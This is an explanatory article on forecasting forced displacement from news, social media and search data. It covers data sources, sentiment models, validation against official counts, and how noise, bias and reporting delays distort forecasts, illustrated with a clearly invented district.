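# Unreliable online text in early warning of displacement: how noise, bias and misinformation distort the signal, and how to handle sources

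## How is online text turned into a warning of displacement?

Displacement is the forced movement of people from their homes. Those who cross a border are refugees, or asylum seekers while a state decides their claims; those who flee within their own country are internally displaced people. War and persecution cause much of this movement, and storms, floods and earthquakes cause much of the rest. An early warning is a forecast or alert that reaches governments and aid organisations in time to act before people move. Since the 2010s, some warning systems have drawn part of their evidence from online text: news articles, social media posts and search queries. This text is plentiful and available quickly, but some of it is false, slanted or copied from elsewhere, and a program that counts words will include it in the count.

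At the end of 2025, conflict, violence and persecution had left 117.8 million people displaced, according to *10 things to know about the Global Trends* (2026) by UNHCR, the UN refugee agency. UNHCR takes its figure for people displaced within their own countries from the Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre (IDMC), which compiles figures for every country it can. IDMC's *Global Report on Internal Displacement* (2026) gives a total of 82.2 million internally displaced people, including 13.6 million who had fled disasters and are not in UNHCR's total.

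All of these figures are stocks, meaning the number of people in a given condition on a given date. A flow is the number of movements over a period, and the same person can add to it several times. Stocks and flows can move in opposite directions. In 2025 the stock of internally displaced people fell slightly, from 83.5 million, while the flow caused by conflict rose by nearly 60 per cent to 32.3 million movements. Ten million of those movements were temporary evacuations from Tehran, and anyone who had gone home by the end of December is not counted in the year-end stock. An aid agency deciding how many tents to send somewhere mostly needs the flow by district and by week, but UNHCR explains that the flow figures in its public database typically cover six months or a year.

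Forecasting estimates a future value, while nowcasting estimates the present value of a quantity whose official figures arrive late. *Nowcasting Daily Population Displacement in Ukraine through Social Media Advertising Data* (Leasure, Kashyap and colleagues, 2023) did the latter after the Russian invasion of 2022. In practice the two overlap, because if the last official count is two months old, a model has to project two months forward to estimate today's figure.

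How far ahead a warning should be given depends on how it will be used. Georgetown University's *Forecasting the Break*, the outline of an early project of this kind, mentions placing shelter, food and medicine where people are likely to arrive, and getting food to villages at risk of famine so that nobody has to leave. In *Predictive modeling of movements of refugees and internally displaced people*, Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz (2022) offer the rule of thumb that an agency that must request supplies six weeks in advance should predict arrivals about two months ahead.

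### Why official counts come late

Researchers turn to tweets because there is no reliable weekly count of displaced people. The nearest thing to one, for movement inside countries, is the Displacement Tracking Matrix of the International Organization for Migration (IOM), a UN agency. Its basic method, described in IOM's *Methodological Framework for Quantifying Displacement and Mobility* (2022), is to ask people with local knowledge how many displaced people are in an area, why they left and when, so the results are estimates. Registering every household gives something close to a census, but IOM does it only where its staff have full access. A proper sample survey needs enough access to pick respondents at random, and fighting tends to prevent both methods. Refugee statistics are delayed because they generally rely on individual registration records that the host government keeps, as UNHCR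 notes, and a person enters those records only after crossing the border and registering.

A lack of money has made this worse. IOM ran tracking assessments in 26 countries in 2024. In 2025 it ran fewer rounds in 19 of them, including 11 where it ran none. At the end of 2025, IDMC had incomplete or outdated data on people displaced by conflict for 73 per cent of the countries and territories it monitored. In Mozambique, the last full assessment was in March, before renewed fighting set off more than 235,000 movements between September and November. The latest assessment for Ethiopia was from August 2024, and the latest for Afghanistan was from July 2023.

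Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz also point out that data are often missing from the regions with the most displacement, because those are the hardest to reach. A model fitted to the remaining data predicts the displacement that enumerators can measure, which may differ from the displacement that actually occurs.

### Choosing drivers, sources and words

Online text is an example of organic data, which people produce through ordinary activity rather than in response to a survey. A research group at Georgetown University has described how to turn it into a forecast, with work on Iraq, Venezuela and Ukraine. The group starts with reasons for moving, before it examines any tweets. Georgetown's *Drivers of Movement* lists sixteen factors, from national conditions such as the economy and politics, through relief, weather and infrastructure, to a household's own members and means.

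Ideally each factor would have a direct measure, such as a death count for insecurity or a rain gauge for drought. In a war, many of these measures are missing or arrive too late, so forecasters use indirect indicators, which are measurable signs that stand in for the cause. For Iraq, *Identifying Meaningful Indirect Indicators of Migration for Different Conflicts* (Singh, Donato and colleagues, 2020) used online discussion of violence as a stand-in for deaths. Discussion of a flood can likewise stand in for environmental conditions. The substitution works only if the discussion rises and falls with what it replaces, and Georgetown University's *Research Methods* includes a separate step for checking this relationship in each conflict. Later problems with the text all weaken this relationship.

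Veldara is an invented district with a market town and some villages near a front line. People call the town "the Mill" after a building that burned down long ago. The last official count, from four months ago, recorded about 40 families leaving each week. The analysts decide to track violence, food, and talk of leaving.

The next step is to choose sources. For Venezuela, Singh and colleagues assembled newspapers from press directories, Wikipedia and keyword searches, and checked that each one was a legitimate newspaper. Many turned out to be government-operated. Unreliable text first enters at this step, and it enters in bulk, because the choice of outlets determines whose account of events the system receives. Language matters for the same reason. If the analysts working on Veldara collect only English text, they will mostly get what foreigners and foreign correspondents write about it.

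Many teams get their data on violence from an existing event dataset, in which each row records who did what to whom, where and when. The two datasets that recur in this field are compiled quite differently.

- GDELT is automated. It refreshes every 15 minutes and machine-translates the news it monitors in 65 languages, according to GDELT Project's *GDELT 2.0*.
- ACLED (Armed Conflict Location and Event Data) relies on human researchers, who draw on more than 5,000 sources in over 100 languages and add upwards of 375,000 events a year, by ACLED's own count. New data come out every Tuesday for the previous seven days.

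The first dataset is faster and the second has people read the reports, but both still depend on the reports themselves. ACLED's *FAQs* (2023) state that it uses social media accounts vetted by its researchers rather than mass scraping. They also acknowledge that every source has some bias, and that ACLED sometimes uses armed groups' statements because nobody else is reporting from the area. When ACLED adds a source, it also codes that source's older reports, because otherwise the added coverage would look like a rise in violence.

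Unlike the other sources, searches make no claims that could be false, but many people look up visas without any thought of fleeing. *Data Innovation in Demography, Migration and Human Mobility* (2022) describes a warning system built by the EU's asylum agency, then called EASO. It combined GDELT events, the agency's own operational data and Google searches on 17 topics, including passports, asylum and likely transit countries. An automatic procedure chose among hundreds of candidate variables to produce warnings for the four weeks ahead.

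Researchers collect posts and articles by searching for words on a list. By 2020 the Georgetown group had about 740 words in Arabic, 815 in Spanish and 850 in Portuguese. Research assistants had developed the Spanish list from the earlier Arabic and English ones, then added words that often appeared near "violence" and "migration" in more than 800 regional newspaper articles. In *Forced Migration from Ukraine*, Singh, Donato and colleagues put "taking train to" under flight, "rockets" under physical insecurity and "rationing" under food, with "Putin" and "gas" as political and economic context. This method picks up any text that contains a listed word, including rumours and advertisements for train tickets.

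### From posts and articles to a weekly number

In one week the collector gathers ten posts and four articles that seem to concern Veldara. A program must then assign each one a place and a topic. It needs a list of place names that includes informal ones, which is why Singh and colleagues gathered slang names for Venezuelan towns alongside the official ones. With "the Mill" on the list, the program matches a post reading "leaving the Mill tonight, road south still open", but it also matches posts about actual mills. A post that names Veldara may also come from a cousin abroad repeating something he heard, which makes it secondhand evidence about Veldara, or perhaps no evidence at all.

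Suppose the matching goes well. Six posts mention explosions or rockets, three are from people who say they are leaving, and one is a complaint about the price of flour. Three of the four articles cover the shelling of the market, and the fourth covers the closure of a clinic.

From here the text becomes three kinds of series. Buzz is the volume of text about a topic for a given place and period. This week's insecurity buzz is six, against two in a normal week, and the buzz about leaving is three, against one. Sentiment is a score for how negative or fearful the wording is. The event series records incidents, and to build it a person or program must decide whether the three market articles describe three shellings or one. They describe one; two of the papers reprinted an agency report. GDELT keeps mentions and events in separate tables for this purpose. By February 2016 it held 326 million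 mentions of 103 million distinct events, or about three per event, according to GDELT Project's *The Datasets of GDELT as of February 2016* (2016). Counting mentions is a useful way to measure attention but a poor way to measure how many times a market was shelled.

Real systems use many such series at once. The Iraq data in *Sparse Bayesian Lasso via a Variable-Coefficient ℓ1 Penalty* (2022) contain 68 series, drawn from Arabic tweets posted from March 2016 to June 2017, with buzz measured separately for different demographic groups.

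Researchers then combine the text series with traditional variables such as past movements, food prices and distances between places. A common framework is the gravity model, in which the flow between two places depends on the characteristics of each and falls with the distance between them. In the Ukraine work, Singh and colleagues averaged each text series over a window of days, shifted the window earlier or later, and related the result to the logarithm of the number of people leaving, adjusting for the day of the week. A retrospective study can place the window anywhere, but a live warning can use only text that already exists.

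For Veldara a very small model will do. Suppose that the analysts have fitted it on earlier months for which official counts exist, and that in those months departures rose with the square root of each kind of buzz, and by a quarter for each shelling. The estimate for next week is then

40 × √(6/2) × √(3/1) × 1.25 = 150 families.

The 40 comes from the old official count and the rest from fourteen pieces of text. If the program had counted the three market articles as three separate shellings, it would have applied the last factor three times and estimated about 234 families. If the local aid agency has set its alarm at 200 families, counting the reprints separately would be enough to set it off.

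### Checking against ground truth

The last step compares predictions with ground truth, the counts of people who moved. Forecasters also use these counts to estimate the model's coefficients, so an error in them distorts both the model and its evaluation. The counts come mainly from UNHCR for refugees and from IOM for movement within countries, while IDMC provides national totals. Where no such data exist, as in Venezuela in 2020, a team may have to commission its own survey.

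These counts are seldom in the form a forecaster wants. IOM's Iraq data gave the number of displaced families in each of 97 districts and the governorate they had come from, and *Sparse Bayesian Lasso* estimated flows by subtracting each period's number from the next. This gives only the net change. Suppose IOM counts 1,400 of Veldara's displaced families now and 1,900 four weeks later. The increase is 125 families a week, so a steady forecast of 150 a week looks too high. But if 100 families went home in that time, then 600 left, and the forecast was right. The Iraq data also contained few recorded movements. Of 57,024 combinations of origin, destination and period, 96.4 per cent recorded none, so anything the model learned about the link between text and flight came from the remaining 3.6 per cent.

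Unreliable text can also get into the displacement figures used to test forecasts. IDMC does little counting of its own and bases its estimates on other organisations' reports. *About our data* sorts these sources into three grades, with governments, UN bodies and IOM's tracking at the top, charities and academics in the middle, and the media, armed groups and affected people at the bottom. IDMC uses the lowest grade mostly to cross-check the others. Where IOM visits regularly, that probably keeps press errors out of the totals. Where the visits have stopped, there is less to check the press against. In 2025 IDMC went through more than 4,500 documents from 630 sources, including media reports, partly to fill such gaps. In a country without visits, a false story repeated by enough outlets could enter both the forecast and the figure used to test it, so comparing the two would not reveal the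 error.

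## How much do news and social posts add to displacement forecasts?

Text is worth collecting only if it improves the forecast, but few displacement studies report results for the same model with and without it. A substitute is to compare the model with a forecast that needs no model, such as persistence, which assumes that the next week or year will be like the last. Persistence is hard to beat because displacement usually continues at about its current level.

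A UNHCR project on climate and displacement divided East, Central and West Africa into cells about 55 kilometres across and sorted each cell's monthly displacement into six bands, from none to more than 500 people. According to UNHCR's *CLIFDEW-GRID* (2025), a set of workshop slides, a model using climate, conflict and demographic data predicted the right band six months ahead 79.5 per cent of the time. Assuming that the band would stay the same was right 73.7 per cent of the time, so the model improved accuracy by only 5.8 percentage points.

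Average accuracy can also hide the value of a warning. Suppose 40 families a week leave Veldara for ten weeks, and then 250 a week for the next ten. A persistence forecast, which repeats the previous week's figure, is wrong only once, by 210 families, so its average error over the 19 weekly forecasts is about 11. A text model that misses by 15 families every week has a higher average error, 15. But in the week of the jump it forecasts at least 235 families, enough to trigger the aid agency's alarm, which is set at 200, while persistence still forecasts 40.

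Matching text to movements that have already happened is the weakest kind of evidence that text improves forecasts. An out-of-sample test is stricter because researchers estimate the model on earlier data and score it on later data, but they usually know how the crisis went when they choose which words and sources to track. Only forecasts issued before the outcome remove that advantage, and the Georgetown studies of Iraq and Ukraine both used past data.

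### Iraq: adding text to traditional data

Singh and colleagues tried to predict how many families would move between places in Iraq from 2015 to 2017. They used hierarchical Bayesian models, which estimate an effect for each place while assuming that the effects in different places are similar. The estimate for a district with few records therefore draws on data from other districts, and the model gives a range of plausible values instead of a single number. They chose these models partly because their data came at different geographical scales and time intervals.

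The team compared models with and without text. According to the researchers' summary, adding buzz and event variables "maintains or improves predictive accuracy over traditional variables alone", which allows for cases where the text made no difference. Migration Data Portal's *Collecting data from conflict zones by using social media and newspaper data*, a short description of the project, says that accuracy improved, but the researchers' more careful wording is the better guide. The text was added to traditional data, so the result does not show that text could replace a displacement count in a country where IOM has stopped making one.

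Arabic tweets predicted movement better than English tweets did, and an earlier study of the raw tweets suggests why. Georgetown University's *Mapping Twitter Chatter in Iraq* collected hundreds of millions of tweets with the English or Arabic hashtag for the Islamic State group, which was then seizing territory. The English tweets were more negative than positive throughout. The balance in the Arabic tweets shifted over time, so it could better reflect events on the ground. Arabic volume and sentiment both seemed to change before displacement did, while English volume did so less clearly.

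This was a comparison of charts after the fact. It also showed that tweet volume varied far more from month to month than the number of newly displaced families did, with spikes after major attacks. A forecast that doubled whenever the tweets doubled would overshoot badly, so the Veldara formula uses square roots to damp the swings.

### Ukraine: a close fit to a simple curve

After the Russian invasion of February 2022, researchers had something they had lacked in Iraq, which was daily counts of people crossing a border. Singh and colleagues used the crossings into Slovakia, Hungary and Poland to compare five sources: Twitter, Google searches, local newspapers, ACLED and GDELT. Written out for one text series, their model is

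E[log y<sub>t</sub>] = βz<sub>t</sub> + δ<sub>d(t)</sub>

where y<sub>t</sub> is the number of people leaving on day t, z<sub>t</sub> is the text series after averaging and shifting, and δ corrects for the day of the week. Because the outcome is a logarithm, β acts as a multiplier. If β is 0.7, one extra unit of z roughly doubles the expected number of crossings. The choice of statistical distribution made little difference to the results.

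When the window is shifted back seven days and reaches three days either side, today's estimate uses text from four to ten days ago. Without the shift, the window would include text from the next three days, which would not be available for a live warning.

The team measured fit with R-squared, the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for, and checked how it changed when they shifted each series earlier or later. Google searches, which are unpublished text, were generally the best source for both looking back and nowcasting. But all five sources picked up the two phases of the exodus, a surge in the first weeks and then a long, lower and steadier flow.

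That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. At the UNHCR workshop, Nathan Wycoff, the statistician who led the full study published in 2024, showed the predictions and asked how seriously to take them. He notes in his slides, which are in the UNHCR collection, that the early pattern is simply "first up, then down". Interest in almost anything to do with Ukraine followed a similar path in those months, so many series would fit the crossings fairly well. The comparison also covers about twenty series, each shifted by up to about 20 days in either direction. That gives several hundred combinations, even before varying the width of the window, so some will closely fit a single rise and fall by chance.

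Wycoff also questioned whether the predictions had any value in the steady phase. The team found that the previous week's mean and searches about food shortages did well in that phase, and it advises that a simple model based on last week's mean is reasonable once the initial surge has passed. For the surge itself, the team picked out different variables, namely the negative tone of GDELT's news and newspaper coverage of health. An analyst in the first week of a new war would not know which variables to trust.

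Last week's mean is available only where someone counted people that week. Singh and colleagues expect countries with sparser flow data to need more variables and models that include uncertainty estimates. Text is probably most useful in those countries, but its accuracy is also hardest to check there.

Google Trends reports interest in a search term on a scale from 0 to 100, not the number of searches, and Wycoff describes the data as useful but difficult to reproduce. *Forced Migration and Information-Seeking Behavior on Wikipedia*, a 2025 study of Ukrainian refugees, tries to get around this by relating refugee flows into Poland to Wikipedia page views, which are available as absolute daily numbers going back to 2015. The study also cites earlier work suggesting that people search more for migration information after a crisis has begun. If that is usually the case, search data are better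 suited to tracking displacement than to giving early warning of it.

### Sentiment, emotion and the time scale

*Understanding the role of sentiment and emotion for predicting forced displacement* (Marahrens, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compares sentiment, measured on a single scale from negative to positive, with emotion, classified into types such as joy, anger, fear and sadness. In principle, an analyst should learn more from emotion, since fear might come before flight and anger before a protest. The study covered almost two million posts in three languages on X, formerly Twitter, according to a University of Notre Dame press release (Stowe, *Social media sentiment can predict when people move during crises*).

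The researchers also compared scoring methods. A lexicon is a list of words with a score for each, and a program adds up the scores of the words it finds in a post. Classic machine learning learns the weights from posts that people have labelled. A pretrained language model has already learned how words are used together from a very large body of text, and needs labelled posts only to adapt it to the task. For example, a lexicon will probably score "Great, another quiet night at the Mill", posted the morning after a bombardment, as cheerful because "great" and "quiet" are pleasant words, while a language model has at least some chance of detecting the sarcasm.

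Pretrained models, including the multilingual mBERT and the Spanish-language BETO, did significantly better than the simpler methods, even with fairly small sets of labelled posts. However, they need more computing power and their scores are harder to explain. An analyst can't look up why mBERT classified a post as negative, as they could with a lexicon.

To connect the scores with movement, the team used a lead-lag analysis, shifting the sentiment series in time against the count of border crossings to find the best match. If the best match pairs today's crossings with sentiment from several days ago, sentiment leads. Sentiment led in Ukraine, and it still did when the team changed the length of the lead and the amount of averaging. Marahrens presented these results for all three crises at the UNHCR workshop:

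| Crisis | Period | Time step | Movement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 24 February to 18 October 2022 | Daily | Across borders | Sentiment led the crossings |
| Sudan | April to August 2023 | Weekly | Mostly internal or to bordering cities | Anger and negative sentiment worked equally well |
| Venezuela | January to December 2022 | Monthly | Mostly to Colombia | Neither sentiment nor emotion worked well |

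Overall, sentiment predicted displacement better than emotion did, but fear may still be connected with flight. The emotion series showed strange patterns, and the classifiers may have mismeasured emotion, according to Marahrens's slides. Newer language models may measure it better than mBERT and BETO, which are several years older than the study, so this part of the finding could change.

The three cases in the table differ in nearly every respect, so they can't show whether text works better for wars than for economic crises. Venezuela's crisis was slower, and Marahrens told Stowe that text seems to work best in conflicts such as Ukraine's and less well where a crisis unfolds slowly. But Venezuela also had a different language and only twelve monthly data points, against more than 200 daily ones for Ukraine. Any of these differences could explain the weak result.

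The evidence for the effect of the time scale is stronger, because the team also tested the Ukrainian data at daily, weekly and monthly steps. The link between posts and crossings weakened as the steps grew longer, though sentiment remained the better of the two indicators. Longer steps can hide the delay between a change in posts and a change in departures. If posts from Veldara turn fearful on a Monday and families leave that Thursday, daily data show a three-day warning, but monthly data put both changes in the same row, so the warning is lost. This limits what social media can add to the many forecasts that can be trained only on monthly or yearly displacement figures.

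In past data, crossings tended to follow a change in sentiment, but this is also not enough to forecast them, because it doesn't show how often sentiment dropped and nobody moved. Marahrens warned that analyses of this kind can trigger false alarms. He recommended using them as an early prompt for closer investigation, alongside economic indicators and reports from the ground.

### Yearly flows and the start of a crisis

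False alarms are easier to count in work on whole countries. Talvi Robledo, Rauh and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Forced Displacement Flows Using Machine Learning with Text Data*, forecast how many people will leave each country in a year and how many will go from each origin to each destination. With only one observation a year, a model given thousands of word counts would find patterns that arise by chance. The team therefore uses Latent Dirichlet Allocation, which groups words that tend to occur together into topics. This reduces a year of news about a country to a few numbers, which are the shares of coverage each topic takes up. An ensemble of decision trees then uses these shares together with facts about the country that change slowly.

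The team presented earlier results at the UNHCR workshop in March 2025. The inputs included more than six million newspaper articles going back to 1989, Google search data for over 400 keywords in 197 languages, past flows, conflict deaths, and economic and political indicators. The team defined a crisis as more than 500 people displaced per million inhabitants in a year, and an onset as the first crisis year after at least one year without a crisis. The model gives each country a probability, and someone has to choose the threshold that justifies a warning. The slides show the results for a strict threshold of 0.6 and a loose one of 0.02.

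| Year | Onsets | Caught, strict | False warnings, strict | Caught, loose | False warnings, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 44 |
| 2020 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 42 |
| 2021 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 43 |
| 2022 | 22 | 4 | 0 | 18 | 23 |
| 2023 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 11 | 15 |
| Total | 52 | 7 | 1 | 39 | 167 |

The strict threshold produced one false warning in five years but missed 45 of the 52 onsets. The loose one caught three quarters of the onsets but produced more than four false warnings for each correct one. Whether that is acceptable depends on how an agency responds to a warning. It could afford to have an analyst look into 40 countries a year, but not to ship tents to all of them.

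Text matters most where past displacement gives no sign of what is coming. Most onsets that followed at least three quiet years came after flows just under the threshold or a high number of deaths, which the model could use directly. Where a country had seen little violence and little flight the year before, the news and search topics accounted for much of the increase in its estimated risk. The team found this using SHAP values, which divide a prediction among its inputs. They show what the model relied on, but not how much worse it would have been without text. The team also says that these crises are much harder to forecast than the others, so text is still weak evidence for them, though it is the best available.

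The workshop slides compare the model's average error on flows between pairs of countries with the error from assuming the same flow as last year. A ratio below 1 means the model did better. The ratio was 0.11 for pairs with no flow, between 0.57 and 0.64 for flows of up to 10,000 people, and 0.94 for larger flows. The model therefore reduced the error by only 6 per cent for the movements that matter most to an aid agency. The presenters say it is "not a spike model". Uncertainty ranges meant to contain the true figure 99 per cent of the time did so for only 44 per cent of flows above 10,000. Some of this weakness on large flows is unavoidable, because grouping flows by their actual size concentrates the unexpectedly large ones in the top group.

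In the 2026 paper, Talvi Robledo and colleagues identify one text variable as central to the forecasts for pairs of countries, namely how much people search for migration terms in connection with a particular destination. Searches also did well in Ukraine. They may have an advantage for this task because a search for a visa, unlike a report of shelling, names the country where the person hopes to go.

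### Asylum applications in Europe

The EU has better records than most places people flee to, which makes stricter tests possible. In *Forecasting Bilateral Refugee Flows with High-dimensional Data and Machine Learning Techniques*, Boss, Groeger and colleagues (2023) built monthly forecasts of refugee flows from 150 countries to the EU and tested them on data the models had not seen. A combination of two tree-based methods consistently did best at horizons of three to twelve months. For the largest flows, this remained true when the model used only Google Trends variables. Because of the out-of-sample test, this is stronger evidence for search data than the fits from Ukraine, though nowcasts based on searches have failed in other fields. The result doesn't show whether news and social posts improve forecasts, because the reduced model left them out.

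The EU asylum agency's four-week warning system uses news data. In *Forecasting asylum-related migration flows with machine learning and data at scale*, Carammia, Iacus and Wilkin (2022) describe how they prepared it. They began with GDELT, which sorts events into 316 types, and reduced its records to one per event. They then kept the 240 types that might drive migration, gave each a positive or negative weight according to how likely it was to displace people, and added up the results in five series covering politics, social unrest, conflict, the economy and governance.

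In principle, counting each event once protects the system from a false surge like Veldara's. The weighting also requires a good deal of judgement before any data enters the model, since somebody has to decide how many people a protest displaces compared with an air strike. The system also has more time to work with than a warning for Veldara would. People who apply for asylum in Europe have usually made a long journey first, so there is time for events at home to reach the news and for the travellers to appear in border authorities' records.

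### Can a forecast do without online text?

Henningsen (2025), in *An Early Warning Model for Forced Displacement*, points out that most people who flee their country go only to a neighbouring one. Her model for UNHCR therefore focuses on the country of origin and estimates the risk, one, three and six months ahead, that large numbers of people will leave it. It uses no social media posts. Its 95 variables cover food prices, disasters, population, politics and the economy, plus records of past violence and forecasts of future violence.

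For each country and month, the model gives probabilities for three outcomes: a sudden rise to a flow above a set threshold, a flow above the threshold without a sudden rise, and a flow below it. The thresholds range from 2,000 to 25,000 people a year, converted to monthly amounts. Henningsen scored the probabilities with log loss, which is zero for a perfect forecast and penalizes confident mistakes heavily. At the lowest threshold, the loss was 0.26 one month ahead and 0.31 six months ahead. At the highest, it was 0.19 and 0.17, so accuracy fell little, if at all, when forecasting further ahead.

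She thinks the scores are better at high thresholds because big crises leave clearer traces in the data. That may be so, but log loss also tends to fall as an event becomes rarer, because a forecaster can score well by nearly always giving it a low probability. Sudden rises made up only about 3 per cent of the observations. The model was also overconfident when it gave them a high probability, which is when an agency would be most inclined to act.

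The benchmark is also undemanding. Henningsen compares the model with a forecast that always picks the most common outcome, not with one that repeats last month's outcome. A country with a large outflow in May will very likely have one in June, so some of the model's success at predicting steady flows must come from this persistence. The flows used to score the model are UNHCR nowcasts, which themselves rely partly on predictive modelling where official figures are late.

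This model also relies on news text, so it cannot serve as a control without text. Five of its indices come from GDELT, and its core is a set of predictions from Conflict Forecast, which draws on topics in newspaper articles. Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, who created Conflict Forecast, also co-authored the yearly forecasts. Henningsen found that models with these predictions consistently did better than models with only older records of violence. This is indirect evidence that news text helps, but the advantage may come partly from timing, since the predictions refer to the month she wants to forecast and the records are up to six months old.

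The effect of the text is also hard to trace inside the model. Henningsen compresses the 95 variables into five components, each a blend of all of them, because the model performs better that way. If a government's newspapers play down unrest and the GDELT index for social cohesion comes out too high, some of the error passes into every component in which the index has any weight, where it is mixed with data on food prices and flood damage.

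## How does an error in the text become an error in the forecast?

A government newspaper that plays down unrest biases the text in one direction, while posts about actual mills that the program mistakes for posts about Veldara's town add random errors. A fitted model can allow for the newspaper's slant if it never changes, but it cannot detect which weeks contained the posts about mills.

| Kind of error | Example from Veldara | Does more text of the same sort help? |
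|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Posts about real mills swell the count in some weeks and not in others | Yes, the errors within a week partly cancel |
| Constant bias | The local newspaper always reports half of the shellings | No, but the model can absorb it |
| Changing bias | The newspaper reports half of the shellings until an offensive begins, then a tenth | No |
| Missing coverage | Two villages have no phone signal, so nobody there posts | No, it comes from places that already have coverage |
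| Shared error | Ten outlets reprint one mistaken agency report | Only if the new outlets have their own reporters |

One incident can cause several of these. If shelling brings down the district's only phone mast, people in some villages stop posting, every source that relied on their posts misses the same events, and the bias in the text changes in the week when analysts most need it to stay constant.

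### Random noise flattens the slope

Even noise that averages out to zero does harm when it affects the variable used for prediction, as Hutcheon, Chiolero and Hanley (2010) explain in *Random measurement error and regression dilution bias*, a tutorial for medical researchers.

Let x be the true level of danger in Veldara and y the number of departures, each expressed as a distance from its average, with y = βx + e. The analysts can't observe x. They have the buzz, w = x + u, where u is noise unrelated to x or e. A regression estimates the slope as the covariance of w and y divided by the variance of w. The noise adds nothing to the covariance, but it does add to the variance:

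estimated slope = β × var(x) / [var(x) + var(u)]

If the danger has a variance of 1, the noise has a variance of 0.5 and the true slope is 1, the estimated slope is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. R-squared shrinks by the same factor, so if the true danger would account for 60 per cent of the variation in departures, the noisy buzz accounts for 40 per cent.

In an invented example with four patients, Hutcheon and colleagues relate blood pressure to the size of the heart. Random errors of 10 units in the blood pressure readings reduce the slope from 1.00 to 0.71, and errors of 20 units reduce it to 0.38. A longer record would only make the estimate "more precisely wrong", but measuring each week more accurately would bring the slope closer to its true value. If Veldara's analysts could collect twice as many independent posts a week and so halve the noise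 variance to 0.25, the slope would rise to 0.8. Averaging posts over several days has a similar effect, but makes it harder to tell when things happened.

Attenuation matters less to a forecaster than to a researcher who wants to know how strongly danger drives flight. As long as future buzz is as noisy as past buzz, the flattened slope gives the right forecast on average at any level of buzz, and "correcting" it would make the forecasts worse. But in weeks of real surges, a noisy signal leads to forecasts that are too low for the largest movements. When danger rises 3 units above its average, buzz also rises by 3 on average, but the model forecasts departures only 2 units above average.

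The flattened slope also becomes wrong when the amount of noise changes. Suppose the analysts replace their word list with a classifier that removes nearly all the irrelevant posts. The old slope of 0.67 is now too flat, so forecasts will be worse than the cleaner text allows until the analysts refit the model. If a crisis instead brings many more irrelevant posts, the old slope is too steep and the forecasts respond too strongly to changes in the text.

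When a model includes several variables, noise in one can also cause the model to attribute part of its effect to another. If food prices rise with danger and analysts measure prices more accurately than danger, the model will attribute some of the effect of danger to food prices. A large coefficient may therefore partly reflect how accurately the variable was measured.

### A constant bias, and one that moves

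A model can absorb a constant bias even if nobody knows about it. If the text reading w is c units too high every week, then y = a + b(w − c), which is the same as y = (a − bc) + bw, so only the intercept changes. If a source always reports half of what happens, the coefficient doubles. Veldara's formula is similarly protected because it divides each week's buzz by the buzz of a normal week. If the collector picked up only half of all posts, a week's buzz of six would become three and the normal two would become one, but the ratio would still be 3.

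This works only if the bias is the same in the weeks the analysts forecast as in the weeks they used to fit the model. Suppose an offensive begins and people write 18 posts about insecurity and four about leaving, with one shelling in the news. The formula gives

40 × √(18/2) × √(4/1) × 1.25 = 300 families,

well above the aid agency's alarm at 200. Now suppose that the fighting also cuts off half the phones. The collector finds nine posts and two, the normal-week figures still come from a time when the phones worked, and the estimate drops to 150. The alarm stays silent although the program has counted every post correctly.

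Economists have had the same difficulty forecasting recessions. Castle, Clements and Hendry argue that forecasts fail mainly because of structural breaks, which are sudden changes in how the data behave, and that a badly specified model does relatively little harm when there is no break. A common type is the location shift, which Economics Observatory defines as an unexpected change in the average value of the data. The start of a war is likely to cause two breaks at once, one in how many people move and one in how much of the violence is reported in online text.

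Testing a model in a new place may not show whether it still works when events are reported differently. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026), on forecasting deaths in intensive care, warns that a model may work for new patients but fail in hospitals that take measurements differently, and recommends checking both. Testing Veldara's model in a neighbouring district that the same newspapers cover would only check whether it works for a new population.

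### Missing coverage and late reports

Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*, measured how long events in Africa took to enter the dataset. They downloaded ACLED every Sunday from June 2024 to June 2025 and noted when each event first appeared. For the week beginning 17 June 2024, the download of 30 June contained 445 events. By 24 December, the count for that week had risen to 870. A forecast that treated the June count as complete would have been based on about half of the events recorded by December.

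Reporting delays varied with political conditions and with the events themselves. In any given week, an event still missing from the data was roughly 19 per cent more likely to appear if it had happened in a democracy than in a closed autocracy, and roughly 19 per cent less likely if it had happened in an autocracy that holds elections. Reporting was slower under government censorship and faster for events with higher death tolls. In Sudan, reports were concentrated in the first five weeks, while in Cameroon an event was most likely to enter the data around week 13. Applying the same correction everywhere, such as doubling the latest week's figure, would therefore overstate recent violence in some places and understate it in others.

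In one contrary result, the events that did appear tended to appear sooner where journalists censored themselves more. Razakason and colleagues suggest that self-censorship may keep some events out altogether instead of delaying them, and a study of delays can measure only the events that eventually appear. Experts can't easily fill the gap either. *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024) drew on the judgement of specialists at the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which compiles another event dataset, but notes that these specialists can't know exactly how many events never reach the news.

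Late reports also make a model look more accurate in tests on past data than it would have been in live use. A researcher who downloads ACLED today to test a forecast for June 2024 gives the model all 870 events, when a live system would have had 445. A fair test needs saved copies of the data as they stood each week.

Better coverage can mislead a model too. Razakason and colleagues recount a dispute that began when Pierskalla and Hollenbach linked the spread of mobile phones in Africa to more violence, arguing that phones help people organise. Weidmann replied that phones also help witnesses reach journalists, so the violence might only have become easier to record. Hollenbach and Pierskalla then added invented events to areas without coverage to represent unreported ones, and still found the link when they assumed that a quarter of events there were missing. Both explanations can be true.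 In Veldara, a new phone mast would raise the event count even if it had no effect on the fighting, which would raise the model's estimate of danger.

### Why ten sources may be worth two

Averaging several sources reduces error only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Take ten sources whose errors each have a variance of 1. The variance of their average is the sum of all their variances and covariances, divided by 10². If the errors are independent, there are ten variances and no covariances, so the result is 10/100 = 0.1. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, there are also 90 covariances of 0.5 each, and the result is (10 + 45)/100 = 0.55. With K sources, error variance σ² and correlation ρ, the general formula is

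σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K].

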